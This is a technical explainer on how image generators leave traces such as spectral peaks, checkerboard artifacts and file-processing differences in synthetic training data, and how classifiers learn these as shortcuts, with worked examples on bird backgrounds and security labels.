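# Spurious features that synthetic data generators introduce and classifiers exploit

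## Synthetic training data, shortcuts and attribution maps

Synthetic training data are images, texts or table rows that a generative model produces and developers use to train another model. Developers turn to them because real data are expensive to collect and label, and because privacy concerns often prevent sharing. Generated data resemble real data but also contain *generator traces*, which are regularities that come from the generator or its processing and that real data lack. A model trained on such data can learn to sort its inputs by these traces instead of by the property its developers intended. It then does well in testing but fails on real inputs.

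### Classifiers and generators

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. Developers train it on labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the right answers. Training gradually changes the model's many adjustable values, called parameters (nearly seven million in the X-ray network described below), so that its outputs move closer to the labels. Nobody writes the resulting decision rule. The training procedure doesn't specify which property of the input the rule should use, and using any property that predicts the label will reduce the error.

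*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position. A simple network learned position. Developers normally test a network on a random part of their data that they set aside before training, but all three rules pass that test because the pictures set aside have the same arrangement. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance.

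Two kinds of generative model come up throughout the literature on generator traces. One is the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train together. The generator turns random numbers into an image or other data. The discriminator receives a mixture of real images from the dataset and fake ones from the generator, and classifies each as real or fake. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two groups better, and adjusts the generator so that more of its images are classified as real. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an early introduction to GANs, compares the pair to a counterfeiter and the police. In theory, training can reach a point where generated data have the same distribution as real data and the discriminator gives every image a one-half probability of being real, but in practice generators don't get that far.

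As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, a diffusion model is trained by gradually corrupting real data until only noise is left, while a network learns to reverse the process. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A class name, a written description or another image can steer the result. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), the leading generators of images, audio and video are based on this method. Both kinds of model leave traces in their images, some of which come from the operations that enlarge a small internal array into a full-sized picture.

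### What developers use synthetic data for

One use of synthetic data is to add examples of a rare class. Medical datasets often contain few cases of a given disease, and industrial datasets can have the same shortage. In 2024, Wimmer, Söllinger and Uhl studied smartphone scans of holographic security labels, which show a grid-like "VOID" pattern once peeled off a product, in *The Risk of Image Generator-Specific Traces in Synthetic Training Data*. Their training set had about 240,000 scans of intact labels and about 20,000 with the pattern, a gap that a generator can in principle fill.

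Sometimes a dataset has too few examples that combine a class with some other attribute. *From Fake to Real* (2023) uses the example of a photo collection in which most of the smiling people are men, so a smile classifier may label an unsmiling man as smiling. Developers can generate examples of the scarce combinations until the subgroups are balanced. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023) applied generated images to medical classifiers with a similar aim.

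Synthetic data can also substitute for private records. A hospital can train a generator on its patient files and release the generated files, so that outsiders can train models without access to real patient data. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) lists this among the potential uses of generated data, along with adding examples to under-represented classes and replacing real training data entirely.

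These uses create different patterns in the training set. The *data source* of an example, written G, is whether the example is real or synthetic and, if synthetic, which generator made it. When a developer adds synthetic examples only to the rare class, G becomes informative about the label, because every synthetic example belongs to that class. Subgroup balancing makes G correlate with combinations of class and attribute. If a released set of synthetic records all came from one generator, G cannot predict the label, and any problem would arise when the model is applied to real records. If a separate generator made each class, G does predict the label.

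### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

The best-known example of a classifier exploiting spurious features involves real images rather than synthetic ones. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. The images also contained clues to their source, such as the small metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the field of view, which differed between sites. A network trained only to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each site.

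The *core feature* is the property that defines the class and that the classifier is meant to use. Here, it is the signs of pneumonia in the lungs. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data but not when the classifier is used. The token is spurious because it gives no information about who is ill at a new hospital. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and works only while the feature's link to the label holds. Geirhos and colleagues call the core feature the "intended feature". Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that ordinary classifiers, which learn only to separate the classes, tend to rely mainly on spurious features when both core and spurious features are available.

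Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen pneumonia case higher than a randomly chosen case without pneumonia (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Their network reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the two institutions it had trained on, and 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Ranking patients only by hospital, without using the image, scored 0.861 on the X-rays from the first two institutions.

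They then varied the link between hospital and disease. Each of five training sets had 10,000 patients from each institution and the same overall rate of pneumonia, and only the division of cases between the institutions changed. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from the two institutions and 0.732 in Indiana. With a rate of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from the two institutions and was 0.641 in Indiana. The tighter link thus raised the test score without making the model any better elsewhere, and probably made it worse there. The decline in Indiana is uncertain because the data included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the uncertainty ranges of the two Indiana figures overlap, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too wide to be due to chance.

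### What is different when the data are synthetic

Developers introduce a spurious feature themselves when they add synthetic data, whereas the metal tokens were already in the X-rays. *Synthetic Simplicity* (Babu, Sathish and colleagues, 2024) treats data source, real or synthetic, as a feature of every image, alongside the anatomy it depicts, and tests whether a network will use it. In the most extreme training set, of heart ultrasound images, every example of one view was real and every example of the other was synthetic. The resulting network was almost always wrong when the pairing was reversed. *From Fake to Real* describes the same risk in subgroup balancing, where synthetic images added to remove one bias can create another because the network learns to rely on differences between real and synthetic images.

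Developers have previously introduced spurious features when assembling data. In 2021, *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reported that networks distinguished COVID-19 from other pneumonia partly by signs of which collection an X-ray came from. This persisted after the researchers had addressed differences in patient age, image processing and positioning, and they could only hypothesize about the remaining signs.

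Developers who generate their own data have one advantage, which is that they can record G for every example. Zech and colleagues had to look for sources of confusion by going through images by hand, and only then learned that two departments of one hospital used scanners from different manufacturers and that one department's images were stored with inverted colours.

Visual inspection is much less help with generator traces. Wimmer and colleagues judged their synthetic scans convincing at first glance. Yet when they trained a network on synthetic scans of intact labels and real scans of peeled-off ones, it misclassified most real scans of intact labels. Generators have improved since, but their output still differs from real data. For *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a *source classifier*, a model that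 tells real examples from synthetic ones, on a standard set of small photographs and the output of a diffusion model. It was right more than 98% of the time. In October 2026 Odunlami and colleagues ran a stricter comparison. They had a vision-language model describe real photographs of bears and big cats, then passed the descriptions to four modern image generators so that the real and synthetic pictures would show much the same things. Many of the synthetic pictures were photorealistic, but a source classifier still separated them from the photographs almost perfectly.

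A task classifier, the model trained for the purpose at hand, may not rely on the difference between real and synthetic data even if a network can detect it. Wang and colleagues also compared the internal features of real and synthetic images in a classifier trained only on real ones, and found that they overlapped a good deal. Adding synthetic images to the training set consistently raised accuracy in their experiments, for example from 97.83% to 98.56% on microscope images of blood cells, although it always took more synthetic images than real ones to get the same gain. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) reported both gains and losses in accuracy, and generated images seemed to help most when the classifiers detected little difference between real and generated data and had room to improve.

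Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 network designs on synthetic images only. Within each generator, the designs that made more errors on synthetic test images also made more on real ones. To test the worst case, they trained a network on correctly labelled synthetic images and wrongly labelled real ones. It misclassified 99.25% of real images and at most 0.5% of synthetic ones, so a network can follow opposite rules for the two sources. They add that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a model. Whether a classifier exploits a generator's trace therefore depends largely on whether the training set makes the trace useful for predicting the label.

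### Attribution maps

Nobody writes down a classifier's decision rule, so researchers need another way to find out which features it uses. An *attribution map*, also called a saliency map, scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. The parts may be regions of an image, words of a text or columns of a table, and image scores usually appear as a heat map laid over the picture. The map is meant to show which parts a particular output depended on, but a person has to judge whether the model *should* depend on them. When Zech and colleagues made such maps for their network that identified hospitals, the maps highlighted the metal token in the corner. But they also found that in an average NIH image about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. A person could recognise the token, but the rest of the evidence was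 spread over most of the picture, as many generator traces are. There are many ways to compute the scores, and these methods also need testing. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tested methods for text by planting words that determined the label and checking whether the methods found them.

### Two neighbouring problems

Shortcuts based on generator traces are easy to confuse with biases that a generator copies from its own training data. A generator trained on the chest X-rays above might well reproduce the metal tokens, and do so more often in pneumonia cases. A classifier could then learn the same shortcut from the synthetic images as from the real ones. The token is not a generator trace, because it is also present in the real data. A source classifier might therefore not flag it, and removing every difference between real and synthetic images would leave it in place. Developers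 have to deal with it in the original data or in how they sample from the generator.

The other related problem is the degradation, often called model collapse, that occurs when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Odunlami and colleagues cite work in which this erased the tails of the original distribution, where the rare cases lie. Model collapse builds up over rounds of training, whereas a shortcut can arise in a single round from a generator trained only on real data, even one whose images look excellent.

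## Traces that image generators leave

The most closely studied source of generator traces is the step in which a generator enlarges its small internal array. The trace this step leaves follows from simple arithmetic.

### Enlarging a small array

Many generators enlarge an array with a *transposed convolution*, also called a deconvolution. This operation multiplies each input value by a short list of weights, the kernel, and adds the products to neighbouring positions in the output. Between one input value and the next, it moves along the output by a fixed number of positions, the stride. A stride of 2 roughly doubles the length of a row.

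Suppose that every input value is 1, the stride is 2 and the kernel has three weights, all equal to 1. The first input value adds 1 to output positions 0, 1 and 2, the next adds 1 to positions 2, 3 and 4, and the one after that adds 1 to positions 4, 5 and 6. Positions 2 and 4 receive two contributions, while positions 3 and 5 receive one. Away from the ends, the output is therefore 2, 1, 2, 1, even though the input was uniform. With a kernel of four ones, every position away from the ends receives two contributions, so the output there is 2, 2, 2, 2.

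Any row of pixels is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a spectrum shows how strong each wave is. The row 2, 1, 2, 1 is a constant 1.5 plus a wave that alternates between +0.5 and −0.5. This wave repeats every two pixels, the fastest a pixel grid allows, so stripes like these appear in the spectrum as a peak at the highest frequency.

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, found that deconvolution layers contribute unevenly to output pixels when the kernel size is not a multiple of the stride. In an image, the unevenness along the rows multiplies the unevenness along the columns, so some pixels can receive four times as many contributions as others, in a checkerboard pattern.

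A real generator learns its weights in training, and these could in principle cancel the stripes. With three weights a, b and c, the output for a flat input alternates between a + c and b, so the kernel 1, 2, 1 gives an even result. But training can also produce stripes where the overlap is even. With four weights a, b, c and d, the output alternates between a + c and b + d, so the kernel 1, 2, 1, 2 gives 2, 4, 2, 4. Odena and colleagues found that trained networks rarely avoided the patterns completely, although they seemed milder when the kernel size was a multiple of the stride.

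They also saw the patterns in generators with random weights, before any training, so adversarial training can't be their only cause. But a discriminator can add to them if it contains a convolution with a stride of 2, because the training signal it sends back then passes through a transposed convolution and reaches some pixels more strongly than others.

One proposed remedy was to enlarge the array by copying each pixel and then apply a normal convolution. This removed the visible checkerboards but not every regularity, because copying leaves a pattern wherever neighboring pixels differ. For example, the smooth ramp 1, 2, 3 becomes 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, which rises only at every other step.

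Such patterns are hard to see in a picture but obvious in its frequency spectrum. In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) studied StyleGAN, a GAN that makes convincing faces and enlarges by resizing. They used a linear classifier, which only takes a weighted sum of its inputs, to distinguish StyleGAN faces from photographs. It was 75.78% accurate using pixels and 100% accurate using frequencies.

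To test whether enlargement was the cause, they trained three versions of StyleGAN on pictures of bedrooms, changing only how much smoothing followed the copying. The linear classifier's accuracy on frequencies was 98.24% with no smoothing, 85.96% with StyleGAN's usual filter and 84.20% with a stronger one. The decline supports their explanation, but smoothing only weakened the trace. A nonlinear network still reached 100% accuracy on all three versions.

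*On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) found that enlargement by copying values biased generators towards too little fine detail, and that smoothed enlargement did so even more. Inserting zeros between the values, which is in effect what a transposed convolution does, biased them towards checkerboards. A generator can therefore leave a trace through missing detail as well as added patterns.

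*Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes how developers can also penalise a generator during training for errors in its spectrum. In the 2021 experiments, such a penalty removed the checkerboard peak but helped less with smoothed enlargement. Frank and colleagues had tried a similar penalty on their GANs, but it either had no effect or made training collapse.

### The spectral fingerprint

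The content of a single picture usually drowns out these patterns, so researchers average over many pictures. The Fourier transform, written 𝓕 below, rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with a horizontal and a vertical frequency, and the magnitude |𝓕| gives the strength of each wave. For n synthetic images S₁ to Sₙ and n real images R₁ to Rₙ, the *spectral fingerprint* is

$$FP(R,S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log|\mathcal{F}(S_i)|-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log|\mathcal{F}(R_i)|$$

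with one value for each frequency. A value of zero means that real and synthetic images have the same average log magnitude at that frequency. A positive value means that the wave is typically stronger in the synthetic images. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.69 corresponds to about twice the strength. Wimmer and colleagues used this formula on their security labels, where the GAN's fingerprint had a clear grid and the diffusion model's had other repeating patterns.

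The two sets could still be distinguishable even if the fingerprint were zero everywhere. The formula discards the phase of each wave, which determines where its crests fall in the picture. It also averages over all the images, so a flaw that appears in only a few of them has little effect on the fingerprint.

A generator's measured fingerprint also depends on which real images its output is compared with. In *Intriguing properties of synthetic images*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) traced a regular pattern in the output of two diffusion models to their training data rather than their architecture. The training photographs were all JPEG files, which are compressed in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and the models had learned to reproduce the block pattern. This pattern would largely cancel out of the fingerprint if the output were compared with those same photographs, but would look like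 a product of the generator if the comparison used uncompressed ones.

### Diffusion models and their decoders

To save computation, many diffusion models work on an array much smaller than the final picture. These *latent diffusion models*, such as Stable Diffusion, remove the noise from the small array, and a separate network called a decoder then enlarges the result into a picture. The enlargement reintroduces the problem that earlier researchers found in GANs.

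Corvi and colleagues examined images from three latent diffusion models. They subtracted a denoised copy from each image to leave mainly fine texture, then averaged the spectra of these residuals over 1,000 images per model. Two of the decoders enlarged their input by a factor of 4, and their images had peaks at multiples of one quarter of a cycle per pixel, which corresponds to a pattern that repeats every four pixels. The third decoder enlarged its input by a factor of 8, and its images had peaks at multiples of one eighth. The models had different training data, but the enlargement factor seemed to determine where the peaks lay.

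*Beyond Spectral Peaks* (Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues, 2025) tested the decoder more directly by compressing real photographs into a latent diffusion model's small array and decoding them again, without any diffusion step. The results looked almost the same as the originals but had peaks in their spectra, though less visible ones than those in fully generated images. Even a small edit to a real photograph with a latent diffusion model therefore probably adds the decoder's trace to the whole picture.

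Diffusion models that work directly on pixels have no such decoder, but Corvi and colleagues found irregularities in their output too. Most of these models use a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input and enlarges it again. *Spectrally Consistent UNet for High Fidelity Image Transformations* (2020) found that a U-Net with transposed convolutions produced regular spectral peaks, while one that enlarged by copying pixels suppressed high frequencies.

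Besides peaks, synthetic images differ from photographs in how power is spread across the spectrum. In photographs, a wave's power is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its frequency. Corvi and colleagues compared each generator's images with the photographs it was trained on, so that differences between collections could not explain the result. The photographs followed the expected curve almost perfectly, but the synthetic images departed from it in some range, usually with too little power at middle frequencies. The generators also reproduced detail along the diagonals poorly. Only some generators trained on a well-known collection of faces matched their photographs closely, and those photographs had already been resized, which changed their spectrum.

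### Information hidden by image translation

An image-to-image translator turns one kind of picture into another, such as a summer scene into a winter scene. Its output can contain a hidden record of the original picture. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) discovered this in CycleGAN, a method that trains two translators together, one for each direction. Their experiment used about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps.

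CycleGAN trains one translator to turn photographs into maps and another to turn maps back into photographs. Discriminators penalise generated maps that don't look like maps and generated photographs that don't look like photographs. A second penalty grows with the difference between an original photograph and the version reconstructed from its map. But a map leaves out roof colours and individual trees, so many photographs correspond to the same map, and an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the original exactly. The translators can keep both penalties low by encoding the missing details in the map as a pattern too faint to affect the discriminator's output.

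In one example, a white roof with a pattern of black dots became a plain grey area on the map, yet the model that translated the map back into a photo restored every dot. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of apparently blank areas of a generated map, they saw a fine texture that a real map lacked. Random noise with a standard deviation of only three brightness levels out of 256 damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as any amount of noise could. JPEG compression also destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, in which neighbouring pixels changed together, did little harm. Most of the hidden information was therefore in weak, high-frequency variation.

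The code extended outside the matching part of the map. When the researchers added a tree to a photograph, the generated map changed far beyond the tree's location, so a person who inspected only the relevant object would miss much of the signal.

A developer might use such a translator to turn common images into examples of a rare class. Every translated image could then contain a faint signal that real examples of that class lack. Compression would stop the return translator from decoding the signal, but Chu and colleagues did not test whether a classifier could still detect what was left. The translator learns to hide information because doing so reduces the round-trip penalty, so the experiment provides little evidence about generators trained without that penalty.

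### Errors of content

Some traces are mistakes in what the picture shows, such as an animal with the wrong number of toes. Corvi and colleagues list several from earlier research. Faces from GANs could have eyes of different colours, odd pupil shapes or unconvincing reflections in the eyes. Pictures from diffusion models could have inconsistent shadows and reflections, because the models did not explicitly represent the scene in three dimensions.

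Errors such as a wrong number of toes behave differently from a spectral fingerprint. They vary from image to image and may be absent from many, so the average spectrum is a poor way to find them. A person can sometimes see them, and they remain after the file is resized or compressed. They can also be in the object that defines the class, where cropping out the background doesn't remove them. Corvi and colleagues noted in 2023 that visible errors were becoming rarer as generators improved.

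Fine natural texture falls somewhere between the two kinds of trace. In *What makes fake images detectable?*, Chai, Bau and colleagues (2020) looked for the small patches that most clearly identified faces as generated. The most common were hair and background, often where the two met. Sharp boundaries occur naturally in photographs but seem to be difficult for generators to imitate.

### File formats and resizing

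Real and generated images can also differ because developers process the files differently. Photograph collections often consist of JPEG files, whereas a developer can save a generator's output in any format and size. Chai and colleagues noticed that these differences had made some of their early detectors look much better than they were.

The effect was measured with a source classifier trained on real faces and faces from one GAN, ProGAN, and tested on faces from other generators. In one version, real and generated files went through the same steps. In each of the others, the real files differed from the generated ones in a single respect, during both training and testing. The scores below are average precision, which measures how well the classifier ranks generated images above real ones. Random guessing gives about 50%.

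| Difference between real and generated files | StyleGAN | Glow | Gaussian mixture | StyleGAN2, other face collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.80% | 47.06% | 54.69% | 52.37% |
| Resizing method | 99.33% | 99.76% | 85.40% | 99.09% |
| Size when saved | 100% | 100% | 97.81% | 100% |
| File format (JPEG or PNG) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With identical processing, the classifier did little better than guessing on most of the unfamiliar generators. Any one of the three processing differences made it look almost perfect. The clearest case is the Gaussian mixture, a simple statistical model that has no transposed convolutions to leave traces. The classifier's rise from 54.69% to 100% on the mixture's images can only reflect the file format.

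The classifier still learned the earlier difference even though all of the files went through a second, identical resizing before reaching it. Chai and colleagues therefore passed the real photographs through the same loading and resizing steps that had prepared the generator's training data. They then saved both sets as lossless PNG files and resized them in the same way. Better generators than the ones used in this 2020 experiment would not remove the problem, since even a perfect generator's images would be easy to identify if their files had been processed differently from the real photographs.

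Applying the same compression to every image can weaken other traces too. Corvi and colleagues found that strong JPEG compression completely hid Stable Diffusion's regular pattern from their analysis, but a classifier may still be able to detect it. Frank and colleagues trained a small network to identify which of four GANs, if any, had generated a picture of a bedroom, and it correctly classified 99.64% of clean images. When they compressed about half of the test images, its accuracy fell to 71.86%, but a network whose training images had received the same treatment reached 94.83%. A task classifier is also trained on images that its developer has already processed, so the 94.83% figure better indicates what it could learn.

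### What recent generators leave

In October 2025 Mandelli and colleagues published measurements of 1,000 images from each of eight widely used text-to-image generators. They built a simple detector without machine learning. It keeps only an image's fine detail, then averages the signal strength at the frequencies where a pattern repeating every 8 or 16 pixels would produce peaks. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of a separate set of real images. They also ran seven existing detectors based on trained networks. The table gives the share of synthetic images flagged by the simple detector and by the best of the seven.

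| Generator | Peaks, 8-pixel pattern | Peaks, 16-pixel pattern | Best trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Leonardo AI | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Midjourney | 100% | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| DALL·E 3 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 59.4% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Flux.1 | 64.4% | 51.6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.6% | 33.4% | 100% |
| Starry AI | 30.4% | 23.3% | 100% |

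For half of the generators, peaks alone identified more than 90% of the images with either pattern. Conditions were favourable because the images came straight from the generators, uncompressed. JPEG compression adds its own peaks, spaced 8 pixels apart, which would probably make the simple detector less accurate. The trained detector's figures cover only synthetic images, so they don't show how often it misclassified photographs as synthetic.

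Mandelli and colleagues then erased the peaks by removing those frequencies and nearby ones. The simple detector lost most of its detections. The best trained detector lost an average of only 1% of its detections when they erased the 8-pixel pattern and 6% when they erased the 16-pixel pattern. For Midjourney images, however, it lost nearly half when they erased the 16-pixel pattern. Another trained detector lost about half of its detections overall. Most of the trained detectors must therefore have used something other than the peaks, so a developer who filters out the visible peaks can't assume that the images are free of traces. The researchers suggest that training on compressed images had taught the detectors to ignore regular grids. The near-perfect separation that Odunlami and colleagues reported a year later also suggests that traces remain common.

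The traces a classifier learns depend partly on its design. Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers*, trained many copies of StyleGAN2 that differed only in their random starting weights. A classifier trained on images from just one copy did not reliably recognise images from the others, but one trained on images from enough copies was extremely accurate. The copies therefore shared some traces and had others of their own. Three types of classifier learned partly different sets of traces, and the smallest appeared to learn only some of those available, perhaps because it had fewer parameters. Developers can train a generator to fool existing detectors, but newly trained detectors generally find other traces. If a small source classifier fails to separate real from synthetic images, a larger task classifier may still exploit a difference between them.

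## How a trace becomes a shortcut

A task classifier will use a trace in the training data as a shortcut only if it can detect the trace, the data source G helps predict the label in the training set, and training favours the trace over the core feature. Developers have the most control over the link between G and the label, because it depends on how many synthetic examples they add and to which classes.

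### Detecting the trace

Even a very small model can detect some traces. In *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) found that a logistic regression, which can only draw one straight boundary, could distinguish a standard diffusion model's images from real ones using just two numbers summarising each image's fine detail.

The researchers attribute this to the noise that the model learns to remove. The noise is equally strong at every frequency, but fine detail in most pictures is much weaker than broad structure, so the noise swamps it within a few steps. The model then has equally few steps to restore it. The model also assumes that each of these steps follows a bell curve, which fits fine detail much worse than broad structure. When Falck and colleagues changed the noise to corrupt all frequencies at the same rate, the images scored about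 as well on standard quality benchmarks, and the logistic regression did poorly at telling them from real ones. A larger network might still have told them apart, as most of the trained detectors did after Mandelli and colleagues erased the spectral peaks.

Whether a classifier can use a trace also depends on how its developer trains it. Some developers train only a final layer on top of a fixed pretrained network, and this layer draws straight boundaries through the network's features. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) examined these features in DINOv3, a general-purpose image network. Images from GauGAN and two other generators formed groups clearly separate from the real images, but images from DALL·E 2, Midjourney and one other generator were mixed in with the real ones. Traces that the fixed features barely register would probably be hard to exploit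 with a final layer alone. However, the evidence is a two-dimensional projection, which can hide differences. If a developer retrains the whole network, it can also form new features that pick up the trace.

### How the data source comes to predict the label

The link between trace and label is strongest when every example of one class is synthetic and every example of the other is real. Whether an example is synthetic then determines its label, so a classifier that detects the trace can predict the label without using any other feature.

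Topping up a rare class with synthetic data comes close to this. To balance the security labels that Wimmer and colleagues studied, a developer would have to add 220,000 synthetic scans of peeled-off labels to the 20,000 real ones, making 240,000 of each kind. A classifier that relied only on the trace would answer "intact" for every real scan and "peeled off" for every synthetic one. It would be right on 460,000 of the 480,000 scans, or 95.8%, but would miss every real peeled-off label. Without the synthetic scans, a classifier that always answered "intact" would score 92.3% and miss the same labels, so the higher score would not mean a more useful classifier.

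An experiment with ten classes produced the pattern of errors that such a shortcut would cause. Paxton, Akagić and colleagues (2026), in *Data Safety*, trained three pretrained networks on small pictures of animals and vehicles made by Stable Diffusion, then tested them on real photographs. The networks did worst on frogs, so the researchers replaced the synthetic frogs with real ones and left the other nine classes synthetic. They measured recall, the share of frog images that a network labelled as frogs, and precision, the share of images labelled as frogs that were frogs.

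| Network | Change in frog recall | Change in frog precision |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| MobileNetV2 | +0.91 | −0.42 |
| Vision Transformer | +0.66 | −0.69 |

After the change, the networks recognised far more of the frogs but also labelled many other things as frogs. Judging by the published scores, about four out of five images that MobileNetV2 labelled as frogs were something else. This would be expected if the networks had partly learned to associate real photographs with frogs, since the only real photographs in training were of frogs. They can't have relied on this alone, because every test image was real and recall for the other nine classes would have dropped to zero, whereas it fell by between 0.01 and 0.35. Paxton and colleagues attributed the result to a disturbed balance between the classes and did not test whether the networks were using the data source as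 a cue.

Mixing real images evenly into all ten classes, which makes G useless for predicting the label, gave much better results. With 10% real images the score for frogs rose sharply, and with 30–40% the networks did about as well as networks trained only on real images. But this mixing also gave the networks real examples of every class, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from breaking the link between G and the label.

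When a different generator makes each class, perhaps because each one is better at a different subject, the classifier only has to recognise which generator made the picture. *Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints* (2026) suggests that this may be easy. It subtracts the average spectrum of Stable Diffusion's images from that of ProGAN's, and the result shows both ProGAN's vertical stripes and Stable Diffusion's bright spots, apparently because the two fingerprints occupy different frequencies.

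Pathak and Dufour found that separately trained copies of a generator can have their own traces, so using the same design for every class isn't enough to avoid the problem. A classifier that learned to tell such copies apart would do very well on held-out synthetic images. Its answer on a real photograph, which has neither copy's traces, would be hard to predict.

### Balancing backgrounds with synthetic birds

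The link is less obvious when a developer balances subgroups, because G may predict the label only when the classifier combines it with another attribute. *From Fake to Real* illustrates this with a classifier that distinguishes landbirds from waterbirds when most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water.

Suppose a dataset has 2,000 real photographs, divided into four groups as in the table below. One developer adds synthetic images until every group has 950 images. Another adds 450 synthetic images to each group. Each developer adds 1,800 images in total.

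| Group | Real images | Added to fill the gaps | Added equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 950 | 0 | 450 |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 900 | 450 |
| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 900 | 450 |
| Waterbirds on water | 950 | 0 | 450 |

On the real photographs alone, a classifier can be right 95% of the time without using the bird at all, by answering "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water. After the developer fills the gaps with synthetic images, each background contains 950 birds of each kind, and the same rule is right only half the time. Knowing only whether an image is real or synthetic doesn't help either, because the real and synthetic sets each contain equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds.

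Together, however, the two clues predict the label well. Among real images, land still usually means a landbird. Among synthetic images, land always means a waterbird and water always means a landbird. A rule that follows the background for real images and reverses it for synthetic ones is right on 950 + 950 + 900 + 900 = 3,700 of the 3,800 images, or 97.4%. On real images, this rule is the same as the old background rule. It misclassifies all 50 real landbirds on water and all 50 real waterbirds on land, even though the developer added the synthetic images to help with birds in these unusual settings.

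| Best rule based on | Real images only | Gaps filled | Equal additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 50% | 73.7% |
| Data source | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Background and data source | 95% | 97.4% | 73.7% |

Adding equal numbers of synthetic images to each group makes the shortcut much less useful. The synthetic images are then balanced by themselves, so a rule that ignores the bird can be right on only half of them. Guessing from the background gets 1,900 of the 2,000 real images and 900 of the 1,800 synthetic ones, which is 2,800 of 3,800 or 73.7%. Knowing whether an image is synthetic no longer changes the best guess, but it does change how confident the guess should be, since land means a landbird in 95% of real images and 50% of synthetic ones. The drawback is that even a classifier that can't detect the trace can still score 73.7% from the background alone.

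The developer who filled the gaps could see a classifier score 97.4% on test images held out from the same collection, even though it had learned nothing about birds.

### A limit on what synthetic images can balance

One might hope that a cleverer choice of additions would make the label independent of both background and source. Theorem 1 of *From Fake to Real* rules this out. Let Y be the label, B the background or other attribute, and D the real dataset. Suppose that D contains two classes y and y′ and two backgrounds b and b′ such that b is more common than b′ in class y, while b′ is more common than b in class y′:

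$$P_D(b\mid y)>P_D(b'\mid y)\quad\text{and}\quad P_D(b'\mid y')>P_D(b\mid y')$$

Then every dataset D̄ that consists of D plus synthetic data satisfies

$$P_{\bar D}(Y\mid B,G)\neq P_{\bar D}(Y)$$

The background and the data source together still give information about the label, no matter how many synthetic images the developer adds to each group.

To see why, count the real images in four groups. Let M be the number in class y with background b, and N the number in class y with background b′. Let M′ and N′ be the corresponding numbers for class y′. The assumption says that M > N and N′ > M′. If the label were independent of background and source, each class would have to make up the same share of the real images on both backgrounds. The ratio of M to M′ would then equal the ratio of N to N′, so that

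$$M N' = N M'$$

But M is larger than N and N′ is larger than M′, so the left side is larger than the right, a contradiction. In the bird example, the left side is 950 × 950 = 902,500 and the right side is 50 × 50 = 2,500. Synthetic images can't resolve the contradiction because all four counts include only real images. Landbirds are 95% of the real images on land and 5% of those on water, whatever the developer generates.

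The same argument proves the theorem's conclusion under a weaker assumption, that the label depends on the attribute within the real data. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 real landbirds and 600 of 1,000 real waterbirds appear on land. Land is the more common background for both classes, so the theorem's assumption fails. But since 900 × 400 is not equal to 100 × 600, the label still depends on the background and the conclusion holds.

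The proof assumes that the real data do not change. A developer could avoid its conclusion by collecting more real photographs of the rare combinations, or by discarding 900 real landbirds on land and 900 real waterbirds on water. Discarding them would leave 50 real images in each group, and the developer could add equal numbers of synthetic images to each. The label would then be independent of background and source, but the developer would lose 90% of the real photographs. Counting each of the scarce real images 19 times in training would have a similar effect without discarding any, but the classifier would train repeatedly on the same 100 photographs.

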